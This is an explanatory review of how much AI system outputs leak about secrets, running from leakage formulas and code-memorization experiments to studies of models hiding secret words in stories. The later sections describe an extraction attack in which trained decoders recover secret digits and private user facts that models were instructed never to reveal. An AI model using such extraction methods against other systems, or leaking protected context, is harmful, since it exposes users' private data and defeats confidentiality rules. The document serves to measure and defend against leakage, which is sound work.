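If a recipient can produce the second output from the first, then the first is never worse for her, because she can produce the second and act as she would have on receiving it. The converse is more surprising. Whenever the first output is never worse, there is a procedure for producing the second from it. The proof uses the set of all channels that someone could produce from C₁. If C₂ is not in this set, a flat boundary separates it from the set, and the numbers that define the boundary are a gain function for which C₂ does better than C₁.

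Anyone who reads "the discount starts at 400 units" can work out that the threshold is below 500, so the exact answer is at least as useful for every decision as the coarse answer "below 500". But many pairs of outputs can't be ranked this way. Suppose another answer reveals only whether the threshold is above 300. It and the coarse answer each leak 1 bit to someone trying to name the threshold, and nobody could work out either from the other. A single leakage score can't rank them for everyone, because the answer about 300 is better for a buyer who wants 250 units and the answer about 500 is better for a buyer who wants 500.

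The theorem also gives a strict definition of functional similarity, in which two outputs are interchangeable for every decision when a reader could produce each from the other. Output B and the memo meet this standard because readers can convert between "82 cents on the dollar" and "18% off". A judge can apply the same idea without formulas by checking whether someone with only the output could reconstruct the restricted part of the source.

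### Messages that enable nothing new

Cryptographers use a closely related definition of a safe message, called semantic security, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in the 1980s. As Issa and colleagues describe it, seeing the encrypted message must increase an eavesdropper's chance of correctly guessing a fact about the original by only a negligible amount. This must hold for every prior, every fact that a computer could work out from the original in a reasonable time, and every eavesdropper with realistic computing power.

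An equivalent definition uses a simulator, a program that never sees the secret but produces messages the recipient cannot distinguish from real ones. If such a program exists, the recipient could have run it herself, so the real message does not let her compute anything she could not have computed without it.

In Blackwell's terms, a message is perfectly safe if a person with no information about the secret could produce it. Its probabilities are the same whatever the secret is, and its leakage is zero for every gain function. Output D, "Large orders earn discounts", is safe in this sense if the system would have given it no matter what the threshold was.

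The cryptographic definition is looser because it tolerates tiny differences and ignores recipients with unlimited computing power, so it can give the opposite result. For example, a copy of the memo encrypted with a short key leaks a great deal to someone who can try every key, but nothing useful to anyone who can't.

Limited computing power can also make the formulas above understate what a recipient gains. Suppose an AI system works out a design from public papers, and an engineer would have needed a year to do the same. The formulas give zero leakage, because a perfect reasoner with the papers would already have worked out the design, yet the output has saved the engineer a year. To count this gain, an evaluator has to compare the output with what the recipient could have worked out in the time available. Rules that classify compilations of public facts respond to the same concern.

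### The worst case over all aims

A company often doesn't know who will read its AI system's answers or what they want. Issa and colleagues therefore study maximal leakage, which is the largest ratio that any recipient could achieve, whatever they want to guess and whatever gain function they have, as long as its scores are never negative. There are infinitely many such aims, but the answer has a short formula:

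maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_y max over x of C(x,y)

For each output, the analyst finds the highest probability that any possible secret gives it, then adds these probabilities up. The leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the sum. The exact answer has four possible outputs, each certain for one threshold, so the sum is 4 and the leakage is 2 bits. The coarse answer has two possible outputs, so the sum is 2 and the leakage is 1 bit. If the coarse answer were right only three times in four, the sum would be 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 and the leakage would be 0.58 bits, and no recipient could improve an expected score by more than 50%.

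A yes-or-no output therefore can't leak more than 1 bit, even if the source is a thousand pages long. It can at most double a recipient's chance of succeeding at any task. That limit is reassuring when the chance starts at one in a million, but not when it starts at one in two, because doubling it could make success certain.

The formula depends on which secrets are possible, but not on their prior probabilities. Issa and colleagues prove this by constructing the worst aim a recipient could have. Suppose 400 is a much likelier threshold than the others. They imagine a recipient who wants to guess a finer detail, such as the number of the file that contains the rule, and who believes that a rule with a threshold of 400 could be in any of many files. Each of those files is then about as improbable as the rarest threshold, so the recipient starts with no strong favourite and gets the full benefit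 of the output.

The result also holds when the recipient has several tries, or decides what to guess only after seeing the output. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022) prove in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* that maximal leakage is also an upper limit for recipients whose score depends on their probability of guessing correctly.

### Average leakage and a single output

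Maximal leakage is an average over everything a system might output, so it can hide rare but severe leaks. Suppose a system refuses to discuss the threshold 99 times in 100 and reveals it the other time. The sum is 0.99 + 4 × 0.01 = 1.03, so the leakage is only 0.04 bits, even though a buyer who gets the revealing answer learns the whole secret.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, propose a measure for one actual output:

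pointwise maximal leakage = log₂ max over x of (probability of x after the output ÷ probability of x before)

For the revealing answer, this measure is log₂(1 ÷ 1/4), or 2 bits, and for the refusal it is 0. Like maximal leakage, it is the worst case over all gain functions. *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) applies the measure to statistics published from a database.

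Saeidian and colleagues compare two systems, each with a secret that has three equally likely values and a maximal leakage of 1 bit. In one, every output leaks 1 bit. In the other, an output that appears one time in six reveals the secret outright. A developer deciding whether to release a system might accept the average, but someone investigating a particular leaked document needs the figure for that document.

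The simpler method of subtracting the recipient's expected score before the output from her score afterwards can fail on a single output. Suppose a buyer is seven-eighths sure that the threshold is 400, and gives 600 and 800 a probability of 1/16 each. She then learns, correctly, that it is above 500. By her own estimate, her chance of naming the threshold has fallen from 7/8 to 1/2, so the subtraction gives negative leakage even though she has learned something important.

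Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, solve this by scoring her old choice and her new one against what she knows now. Her old guess of 400 has no chance of being right and her new guess has a chance of 1/2, so the leakage is 1/2. People normally judge a warning this way. If someone learns that a bridge is closed, the benefit is that they avoid a wasted journey, even if they are now less sure how to get home.

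The new measure works only if the analyst knows which of two states of knowledge is better informed. Soares and colleagues also show that a filter can help a snooper in a particular case, even if it can't on average. In their example, a program answers a yes-or-no question about a health database and deliberately gives the wrong answer a third of the time. A second program, the filter, then changes half of the "yes" answers to "no". This can't help a snooper on average, because the filter only processes the first program's output. But when the filter happens to change a wrong "yes" to "no", a snooper who sees only the final answer guesses correctly instead of being misled by the first.

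### Several outputs together

People usually ask an AI system more than one question. Issa and colleagues prove that when outputs each depend on the secret but not on one another, their combined maximal leakage is at most the sum of their separate leakages. Suppose a buyer gets the coarse answer and also learns whether the threshold is in the pair 200 and 600 or the pair 400 and 800. She receives 1 bit from each answer, and the 2 bits together identify the exact threshold.

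The total leakage from several outputs is often lower than the sum of their separate leakages. Kawamoto and colleagues consider two independent reports on a yes-or-no secret, each 90% accurate. The maximal leakage is about 0.85 bits for each report alone and also for the two together.

The rule applies only to the worst case over all aims, and it can fail for a particular recipient. Suppose someone is already 90% sure that the secret is "yes". One report with 90% accuracy never gives them a reason to change their guess, so an evaluator who tested two such reports separately would measure zero leakage for this person from each. Kawamoto and colleagues calculate that the two reports together raise the person's chance of being right from 90% to 97.2%, because two reports of "no" are enough to change their guess.

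Outputs that depend on one another can break the rule completely. Suppose one output is the result of a coin toss. The other gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question if the coin landed heads, and the opposite answer if it landed tails. Neither output alone helps a reader guess the correct answer, but together they reveal it. Kawamoto and colleagues use the same construction, with random bits, to show that two outputs that each leak nothing can leak the whole secret when combined.

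An output that leaks less by itself than the one it replaces can still leak more when combined with what the recipient already has. Suppose a buyer already has the coarse answer, so giving it to her again adds nothing. A replacement that separates 200 and 600 from 400 and 800, but is right only three times in four, leaks less by itself, since it raises the chance of naming the threshold from 1/4 to 3/8 instead of 1/2. But combined with the coarse answer, it raises her chance from 1/2 to 3/4. Being safer for one aim, such as naming the threshold, therefore doesn't guarantee that a replacement is safe in combination. Américo and colleagues prove that a replacement is sure to be safe in any combination if, for the recipient's prior, it is no more useful than the original for any gain function.

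It is harder to limit leakage when outputs feed into one another, as when one AI agent writes notes and another uses them to answer a question. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, study networks of this kind. Earlier limits mostly covered secrets with two possible values, and theirs allow any finite number. If one set of outputs multiplies a recipient's chances by at most a, and the next output multiplies them by at most b relative to the material it draws on, then

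combined factor ≤ ab − (b − 1)f

where f is larger when the earlier material is likely to be the same whatever the secret is. The main version requires the outputs to be sufficiently distinctive. For each output, the analyst takes the second-highest probability that any secret gives it, and these must add up to no more than 1. The coarse answer fails this condition, because two thresholds make each of its outputs certain and the total is 2. Makur and Singh give a looser condition for secrets with four values, but the general problem remains open.

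Recipients can also choose each question after seeing the last answer. If the manufacturer gives quotes freely, a buyer can find the threshold with two questions. She asks about 500 units first, and then about 300 or 700 depending on the result. A buyer who had to fix her questions in advance would need to ask about all three quantities. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that a fixed list can always do as well as adaptive questioning, and needs to be at most *n* times as long, where *n* is the number of different questions available. This limit is useful for a database that accepts twenty kinds of query, but much less so for a chatbot, which accepts practically any question and whose answers may depend on the earlier conversation.

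### Unknown recipients and overcautious limits

Critics can object that nobody knows the prior. A company can't list what every possible reader believes about its prices, and those beliefs may greatly affect leakage for a particular aim. Maximal leakage avoids most of this problem because it needs only a list of the possible secrets. Saeidian and colleagues, whose measure needs a prior, reply that people can often estimate one from public data, such as population maps when the secret is someone's location.

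The channel may be a bigger difficulty for language models. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and grows as the rarest secret becomes less likely. A model can write so many different paragraphs that an analyst has to group them by meaning before counting them, which requires a judge. Researchers have measured leakage from language models by having other models guess the secret, but a failed guess may only mean that the guesser was weak.

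The evaluator also does not know the recipient's aims. Taking the worst case over all gain functions addresses this problem, but the worst aim may be one that no real person has, as in the file-number example. An evaluator who knows something about the likely recipients can do better with a short list of realistic gain functions, such as a rival's profit from a bid or a customer's bill. However, a recipient may have an aim that is not on the list.

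Worst-case limits can also forbid nearly everything. In an extreme example from Issa and colleagues, a secret number can be any size and a system adds random noise to it before publishing. Maximal leakage is then infinite, however strong the noise. Differential privacy, a widely used guarantee for databases, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Kurri and colleagues describe it as very strict and limited in its uses. In practice, organisations may loosen it until it guarantees little. Saeidian and colleagues cite a finding that Apple's system could use a total privacy budget of 16 a day, which on the usual scale allows one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of nearly nine million.

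One way to reduce leakage is to give less detail instead of adding more noise. The coarse answer never leaks more than 1 bit, however finely the manufacturer sets its thresholds. Issa and colleagues find a similar advantage in a model of remote logins, where an eavesdropper can learn about a password from the timing of keystrokes. Sending the keystrokes in batches at fixed intervals leaks a quarter less than delaying each one at random, for the same average wait. The designer can reduce the leakage as far as they like by lengthening the intervals.

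Another answer is to let outputs exceed the limit occasionally. Saeidian and colleagues define a guarantee under which the leakage of an output stays below a chosen level with, say, 99% probability. They leave the designer to decide whether the remaining 1% is acceptable. It might be acceptable for a discount threshold that one buyer asks about once. If a million users ask about a weapon design, about ten thousand of them could receive an output that exceeds the limit.

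## Comparing what code does with how it is written

The leakage formulas are hard to apply to a chatbot's prose. Software is easier to test because an evaluator can run the original program and a model's version on the same inputs and check whether the results agree.

The manufacturer's pricing rule takes two lines in the programming language Python:

```
def price(units):
    return units * (8.20 if units >= 400 else 9.40)
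```

Any program that gives the same price as this one for every order contains the whole rule, however it is written. But an evaluator can try only some of the possible orders. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of AI-written code, points out that two programs that agree on a limited set of inputs may differ on others.

### Four types of code clone

Software engineers call similar pieces of code clones. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition, but researchers usually sort clones into four types, which *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) gives in roughly these terms:

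| Type | Differences from the original | Example with the pricing function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only spacing, layout and comments | Adds a comment about the discount |
| 2 | Also names, data types or fixed values | Renames "units" as "quantity" |
| 3 | Also some added, removed or changed statements | Adds a line that rejects negative orders |
| 4 | Different structure, same function | Looks up the rate in a table of order sizes |

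Two pieces of code can be Type 2 or Type 3 clones without doing the same thing, because these types are defined by how the code looks. Changing 400 to 900 in the pricing function still produces a Type 2 clone, but one with the same wrong rule as output A. Output B corresponds to a Type 4 clone. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) describes Types 3 and 4 as fuzzy, because researchers may disagree about how similar two pieces of code must be in structure or function to qualify. Anyone testing for copied behaviour therefore has to choose a cut-off for similarity.

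### Running the original and the model's version

Meeus and colleagues looked for functional memorization, in which a model reproduces the logic of a function from its training data without reproducing its wording. They studied four open models, the largest of which was OLMo-3-32B. For each one, they compared a version from before a late stage of training (the reference model) with a version from after it (the target model). A function from the code used in that late stage counted as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

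- The target model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the test inputs.
- The BLEU score between that version and the original was below 0.75.
- The reference model's version behaved like the original on fewer than 80% of the inputs.

The functions were written in five programming languages and were 10 to 50 lines long. A small Llama model first selected those with logic that an owner might want to keep private, such as a pricing formula or a fraud rule. Only 7–10% passed this filter. The target and reference models then received each function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and wrote the rest of the function.

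The measure of behaviour is a match rate:

match rate = (1/N) × Σₖ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(x*, Iₖ)]

Here x is the original function, x* is the model's version, and I₁ to I_N are the test inputs. Exec is everything an observer can record when the function runs. The bracket equals 1 if the two records are identical and 0 otherwise, so the match rate is the share of inputs on which the two versions agree.

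Most functions from real software can't run alone. They may need a database, a web service or another part of the program, and some change a file instead of returning an answer. Meeus and colleagues therefore gave each function to a coding agent, an AI system that can write and run programs. They used Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, and it worked in four steps:

1. It read the original function and the file around it, then designed ten inputs meant to exercise every branch of the logic. Its instructions forbade it to look at the models' versions while doing this.
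2. It built stand-ins for whatever the function needed, such as a fake web service that gave realistic replies and recorded each request.
3. It ran the original and both models' versions under identical conditions.
4. It compared returned values, errors, printed text, changed files and outgoing requests. All of these had to agree for a match, apart from tiny rounding differences.

The agent discarded any input that crashed the original, and recorded a mismatch if only a model's version crashed. A result counted only if at least eight inputs worked, they ran at least 80% of the original's lines, and they produced at least two different outcomes.

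About 90% of the functions met these requirements. The agents succeeded with 90.2% of the functions in one Python collection, compared with 12.8% for a simpler method. There, the same Opus model proposed the inputs and wrote the surrounding code, with one chance to correct an error. The agents were slow, taking two to five minutes per function on average. The scores were also not perfectly consistent between agents. When the researchers repeated the scoring with OpenAI's Codex agent, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79.

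### What the models reproduced

The share of filtered functions that met all three conditions varied by model and language. It was 1.0–3.4% for OLMo-3-32B, with the highest rates in C and Rust, 0.7–2.8% for a smaller OLMo model trained on the same data, and 0.3–0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. The same before-and-after comparison found near-verbatim copying at rates of 0.3–1.0%, so in the largest model, a search for copied text alone would have missed at least as much as it found.

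One of the functions calculates a salesperson's commission. The original contains a table of four rates for each of three Bulgarian cities, Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. In Sofia, the rate is 5% on sales up to 500, 7% up to 1,000, 8% up to 10,000 and 12% above that. The models received only the opening line, which gives the function's name and its inputs, a city and a sales volume.

The target model wrote a function with the same three cities and sales thresholds as the original. In the printed listing, eleven of its twelve rates are correct, and the wrong one is Sofia's lowest rate, given as 5.5%. The function's BLEU score was only 0.26 because the code was arranged differently, storing the rates without the thresholds and choosing between them with a chain of conditions. It also returned zero for an unknown city, where the original reports an error. Its match rate was 0.8. The reference model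 made up flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, and its function matched on none of the inputs.

The commission function is one of the 92.2% of matches that the BLEU test missed for OLMo-3-32B. Some of the 66.9% of flagged functions that failed the behaviour test also gave away a great deal. One original function fetched book ratings from Goodreads, using a secret access key written into the code. The target model reproduced the web address, the form of the request and the way of reading the reply, but put a variable name where the key should be. This version had a BLEU score of 0.88 and a match rate of 0. It did not reveal the key, but it revealed nearly everything about how the program collected its data.

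*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that copied wording was also a poor guide to whether whole projects worked. AI agents had to build 186 real projects from scratch, using a written specification for each and no internet access. Three of Anthropic's models each had 24 to 30 projects in which more than half of the 12-token sequences they wrote also appeared in the original code. Their success rates on these projects were 0.6 percentage points lower, 5.3 points higher and 9.6 points higher than on their other projects. A project had to pass every hidden test to succeed, so some of the failed copies may have done most of what the originals did.

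OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61.2% of the projects, although no more than 14.35% of its sequences in any project matched the original. The specification described what each program should do, so this result is not evidence of a leak. Matching behaviour suggests memorization only when the prompt doesn't reveal that behaviour, so Meeus and colleagues left out the written description that often follows a function's opening line.

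### Cheaper substitutes for running code

Running code to compare what it does takes several minutes per function, which adds up for a large body of code. Meeus and colleagues used 4,510 Python functions with known match rates to check whether faster measures could find the same matches. They tried comparing wording, embeddings and structure. The structural measures either compare trees of each function's grammatical parts or trace how values pass from one variable to another. They also asked AI judges to read both functions and rate their equivalence. The table shows the share of true matches each kind of measure found when its cut-off was set to wrongly flag 1% of non-matching functions.

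| Measure | Share of matches found |
|---|---|
| Wording | 26–29% |
| Structure | 27–34% |
| Embeddings | 27–30% |
| AI judges | 37–68% |

BLEU found 29% of the matches with this looser cut-off, so the strict cut-off of 0.75 explains only part of the 92.2% miss rate in the main experiment. Comparing structure or embeddings did little better, probably because a wrong number hardly affects the score, as with output A.

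The best judge, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt that asked specifically about equivalent logic, found 68% of the true matches. There were only 89 of them, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 58% to 78%. With another prompt, the same model found 37%. The researchers used only a Llama model to judge the remaining collections, which covered all five languages, and it found between 11% and 41%. For Rust, the prompt that had worked best with Sonnet made Llama less accurate than BLEU.

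Other research on AI judges has mixed results. *Functional Entropy* had Gemini 2.5 Flash group programs it considered equivalent, then ran the programs. In more than 93% of the groups, all the programs behaved the same way. This check could find programs that the judge had wrongly grouped together, but not equivalent programs that it had wrongly separated.

Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, measured both kinds of error with programs people had written for coding contests. Their best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, made more of both errors on harder problems. It recognised 83.0% of equivalent pairs at the easiest level and 54.2% at the hardest, while the share of non-equivalent pairs it called equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. When the researchers asked about the same pairs three times, 18% of the verdicts changed. Newer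 models corrected some of the persistent errors, but Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both repeated 24 of the 81 that the researchers examined.

Sun and colleagues also found that o4-mini was more likely to call two different programs equivalent if they had a similar structure. This is a particular problem for leak detection, where the judge has to distinguish a real copy from one with a crucial number wrong. An auditor could use a judge to select suspicious functions and run only those, but would never see the matches the judge missed.

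### How good a control the reference model is

Nobody appears to have repeated the main experiment yet, but its own data and some related research show where the inference from it is weak. The experiment uses the reference model to exclude functions that any competent model could write. Without it, the counts would be much too high, since 6.3% of the reference model's versions in the C collection behaved like the originals.

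An ideal reference model would differ from the target only in never having seen the function. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorization by this comparison:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

They trained 400 models on each of three text collections and gave each model a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models had therefore seen any given document, and about 300 had not. OLMo-3-32B is nearly 300 times larger than these models, so training hundreds of copies of it would be far too expensive.

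Using an earlier version of the same model as an approximation takes little compute, but the earlier version is worse at coding. On a standard set of 164 coding problems, the OLMo reference model solved 61 and the target solved 84. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some functions may therefore have passed the test because the target had become better at coding in general.

One of their Rust examples shows how this could happen. The original combines a key with a number, computes a code called an MD5 hash, checks whether it starts with five zeros, and returns the next two characters. The reference model's version included the same hash and check, but its output matched the original's on none of the inputs because it called outdated library functions, added an unnecessary condition, and returned the wrong pair of values. The reference model had evidently already learned much of this logic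 but could not write a correct version.

The control can also make the count too low. Some of the code had appeared in earlier training, so the reference model could have memorized it too. Any function that both models reproduced for this reason was excluded from the results.

A developer who can train new models can make a fairer comparison. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits a collection at random into two halves and trains one model on each half in the same way. It measures memorization by how much more probability a model gives to a text from its own half than the other model does. Because both models get the same amount of training, neither should be a better programmer overall. The paper applies the method to the exact wording of essays, job applications and medical cases, but an evaluator could run the two models' code instead. A single pair of models would give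 a noisier answer than hundreds, and the comparison would not detect any rule that appeared in both halves.

### Common rules and duplicated code

OLMo-3-32B tended to reproduce the rules that appear many times in its training data. Meeus and colleagues searched that data for semantic near-duplicates, meaning functions with very similar embeddings but different wording. Python functions that the target model matched in behaviour but not in wording had 83 semantic near-duplicates on average, compared with 14 for functions that it matched in neither. Copying of text was associated with textual near-duplicates instead. The pattern held in all five languages, and the commission function also had several near-duplicates with similar logic.

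The researchers did not add or remove duplicates to test whether they cause memorization. They also formed these groups without using the reference model, so some of the matched functions may simply have been easy to write. Still, seeing one rule in many forms plausibly teaches a model the rule rather than any particular wording. Developers routinely remove repeated text from training data, and Meeus and colleagues suggest also removing semantic duplicates.

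Duplication makes it harder to say whose code a model learned from. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, omitting one of many similar documents changes little. In their study, a formulaic notice about stock options scored about 0.04, while an unusual news report in capital letters scored 0.65. Meeus and colleagues in effect removed a whole stage of training, including every variant of a function in that stage's data, so their method can indicate that a model learned a rule from that data but can't trace the rule to one owner's file.

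The content of a function also affects how much a match reveals about its origin. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models to give the ID numbers of invented job applicants. A hidden rule determined each number from the applicant's other details. When the rule was easy and training stopped at the usual point, the models learned the rule and memorized almost no individual numbers. When the rule was too hard, they linked each number to the applicant's name. Commission rates for three cities also can't be worked out from a function's name, so a model that gives eleven of the twelve correctly has almost certainly seen them somewhere.

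A match on a textbook algorithm is much weaker evidence, because thousands of public programs contain the same logic. Other features of the code, such as its running time, can sometimes help. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) timed ten models' versions of a standard algorithm for finding the shortest network that connects a set of points. The running times fell into two groups, each close to that of a human-written program. Maveli and colleagues consider this consistent with the models recalling two different programs, although there may be only a few natural ways to write the algorithm.

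### Partial leaks and the choice of functions

The commission function barely qualified as memorized. One more mismatch among the ten inputs would have lowered its match rate to 0.7 and removed it from the count, although a rival would have learned just as much from it. Partial leaks below the cut-off may therefore be common. They can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. When Meeus and colleagues trained OLMo-3-32B to stop producing memorized functions, match rates tended to fall faster than BLEU scores. The researchers warn that changing a single branch can spoil the match while leaving most of the logic in place.

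A wrong rule can also pass the cut-off. Suppose a model rewrites the pricing function in new words but sets the threshold at 900 units. An agent tests orders of 100, 200, 300, 399, 400, 900, 1,000, 1,200, 1,500 and 2,000 units. The two versions disagree only at 400, so the match rate is 0.9 and the rewritten function counts as equivalent. A buyer who relied on it would still make the same mistakes as one who relied on output A.

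Another limitation is that the rates of 0.3–3.4% apply only to the small share of functions that passed the filter for meaningful logic. The rate for ordinary code could be higher or lower. The filter was also unreliable. The Llama model was instructed to reject coursework and programming puzzles, yet several of the published examples appear to be just that. A function for speeding tickets, which allows drivers an extra 5 on their birthday, has the same rule as an exercise on the teaching site CodingBat. The Rust function that looks for five zeros follows a 2016 puzzle from Advent of Code, an annual series that the instructions named.

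Thousands of people have published solutions to such exercises, which would help explain the many semantic duplicates. The experiment is good evidence that models can reproduce a familiar rule in new wording, but much weaker evidence that they would do so with a confidential rule that appeared once in their training data. But a company's code may contain the same rule in several places, such as its website, its billing system and the tests for both. Training a model on all of that code would expose it to several versions of the rule, even if nobody outside the company had published it.

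## Outputs that reveal a secret without stating it

Running code can expose a pricing rule copied into it, but some outputs carry a secret that is in neither their wording nor their meaning. A model with a customer's PIN in its context might write a list of random numbers that leaves out the PIN, but choose slightly different numbers than it would have with another PIN. Neither a text match nor a human reader would find the PIN in the list, but someone who knows how the model tends to choose numbers may be able to work it out.

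### Secret words in stories

The stories in Holtzman's experiment are a mild case of revealing a secret without stating it. Each model received one of fifteen secret words, ranging from "violin" and "lighthouse" to "justice" and "invoice", in its standing instructions and wrote a story of five to eight paragraphs. A guesser, normally another copy of the same model, chose between two stories and matched them to the secret words up to 79% of the time. Some guessers favoured whichever story came first, so every pair appeared in both orders.

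Some of the stories gave strong hints. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a harder test, the guesser read a single story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word. It succeeded with 14 of 30 stories by Opus. People would presumably have guessed some of these too, although Holtzman did not run a formal test with human readers.

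Holtzman also tried a stricter instruction, to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret. The table shows how often the guesser chose the right story out of two.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
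| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

A score far below 50% is as informative as one far above it. Under the stricter instruction, GPT-5.4 picked the wrong story so consistently that reversing its answers would have made 91% of them correct. The models had steered their stories away from their secrets. Opus, told to hide "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. But to use this clue, a reader has to know that the model was avoiding something, and even then the task is hard. When Holtzman told the guesser to look for conspicuous absences, its score on Opus's stories rose only to 59.5%.

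Short jokes did not reveal the secret, with scores between 46% and 55%. The models mostly told a few stock jokes whatever the secret was, and Opus told the same one about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Jokes several paragraphs long revealed the secret for some models. Five-paragraph essays revealed it only for Llama 4, though they are nearly as long as the stories. The number of free choices a model makes therefore seems to matter more than the length of the text.

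In the decoy condition, the model received the real secret and a second word to focus on instead. For Llama 4, the score for the real secret fell to 51%, while the guesser matched the decoy to its story 71% of the time. Opus and DeepSeek improved by 16 to 19 points, and Sonnet barely improved. When the guesser named words freely in 75 decoy trials, it found the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both in one story. One concept seems to dominate each story, so a decoy can sometimes displace the secret.

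A detail can influence a model's output even when it isn't secret. *Guilt by Association* (2026) measures how an irrelevant detail, such as a liking for koalas, affects what a model writes next. The leak rate is the share of prompts for which the text is closer in meaning to the detail than text written without it. Ties count as half, so chance is 50%. Every model stayed above 50% even when the detail was about someone other than the person in the question. Holtzman likewise found that four of the five models in the table scored 97% to 100% when they were not told to keep the word secret. Telling them to keep it secret reduced leakage for those four and made no difference for Opus.

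### The predicate inference game

Holtzman's guesser needed no training. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, looked for fainter signals, using an adversary who first studies one particular model. They describe the problem as a game about a predicate, a statement about the model's context that is either true or false, such as "the user is pregnant":

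1. A challenger picks a model and a context that contains private information.
2. The adversary sends the model an agreed number of prompts from an allowed set and reads the answers.
3. The adversary says whether the predicate is true, and wins if that is right.

The adversary sees only text, as an ordinary customer would. Before the game, she gives the public version of the same model contexts that she wrote herself and collects its answers. She can then estimate how probable each answer is when the predicate is true (b = 1) and when it is false (b = 0). During the game, she chooses the value of b that makes the answers she received most probable:

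guess = the b with the largest P(answer 1 | prompt 1, b) × P(answer 2 | prompt 2, b) × …

In effect, she is estimating the channel, which is the table of probabilities that the leakage formulas use. There are too many possible answers to count, so Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models, called decoders, to estimate the probabilities. For numbers, they replaced the yes-or-no predicate with a choice among ten digits.

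Researchers tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each model's instructions contained a random number and an order never to reveal, hint at or encode it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, then carried out harmless tasks, such as listing random numbers or writing a recipe.

Decoders used these answers to recover every two-digit secret held by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, where a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries, they recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini. The 82% depended on choosing each request based on the digits already recovered, and fixed prompts recovered only 44% from Opus. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable about secrets of four or more digits.

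### Channel entropy

Counting correct guesses does not show how confident a decoder was. Fairoze and colleagues therefore also report channel entropy, the uncertainty about the secret that remains after the decoder has read the answers:

channel entropy = Σᵢ average of −log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability that the decoder gave to the correct digit in position i. The average is over the test secrets and the sum is over the positions. A decoder that has learned nothing gives each digit a probability of 1/10, which costs 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 bits for a two-digit secret. One that always gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 scores 2 bits for two digits, and a perfect one scores 0. A decoder that is often confidently wrong scores worse than 6.64. These are the best results for two-digit secrets:

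| Model | Digits recovered | Channel entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 bits |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 bits |
| No leakage | 10% | 6.64 bits |

Each figure is the best across all the prompts and decoders the researchers tried, so an attacker who had to choose one combination in advance would probably do worse. The two-digit test was also fairly easy, because every test value had occurred in the decoders' training data. In the four-digit test, only 5 of the 98 test values had, so the decoders must have learned something general about how a secret changes a model's output. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets did almost no better than chance, which shows that the signal was not an artefact of the training procedure.

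Channel entropy depends on both the model and the decoder. A low value is good evidence of a leak, but a value near 6.64 may only mean that the decoder was too weak to find one.

Fairoze and colleagues checked whether the models were just writing some of the secret's digits in their answers. They gave each model a one-digit secret and 178 requests that real people had sent to chatbots, then deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder that used embeddings still identified Opus's digit 61.3% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, features based on the length of the answers were enough to identify the digit 41.3% of the time. Ordinary prose may not reveal much more than this, since answers to creative and conversational prompts revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets.

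### Facts about a user

Assistants often store facts about their users and place them in the context of later conversations. Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus random selections from 15 such facts about one fictional user and set it routine writing tasks. A decoder then judged whether a given fact had been in the context. Its advantage over chance was 0.319, measured as the share of facts it correctly reported as present minus the share it wrongly reported as present. A second language model, which only searched the text for facts repeated outright, had an advantage of 0.058.

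One of the texts was an email explaining a change in the user's productivity at work. It mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, and both methods detected that fact. The context also included the fact that the user had read two books about adoption. The email didn't mention adoption, but the decoder detected this fact too.

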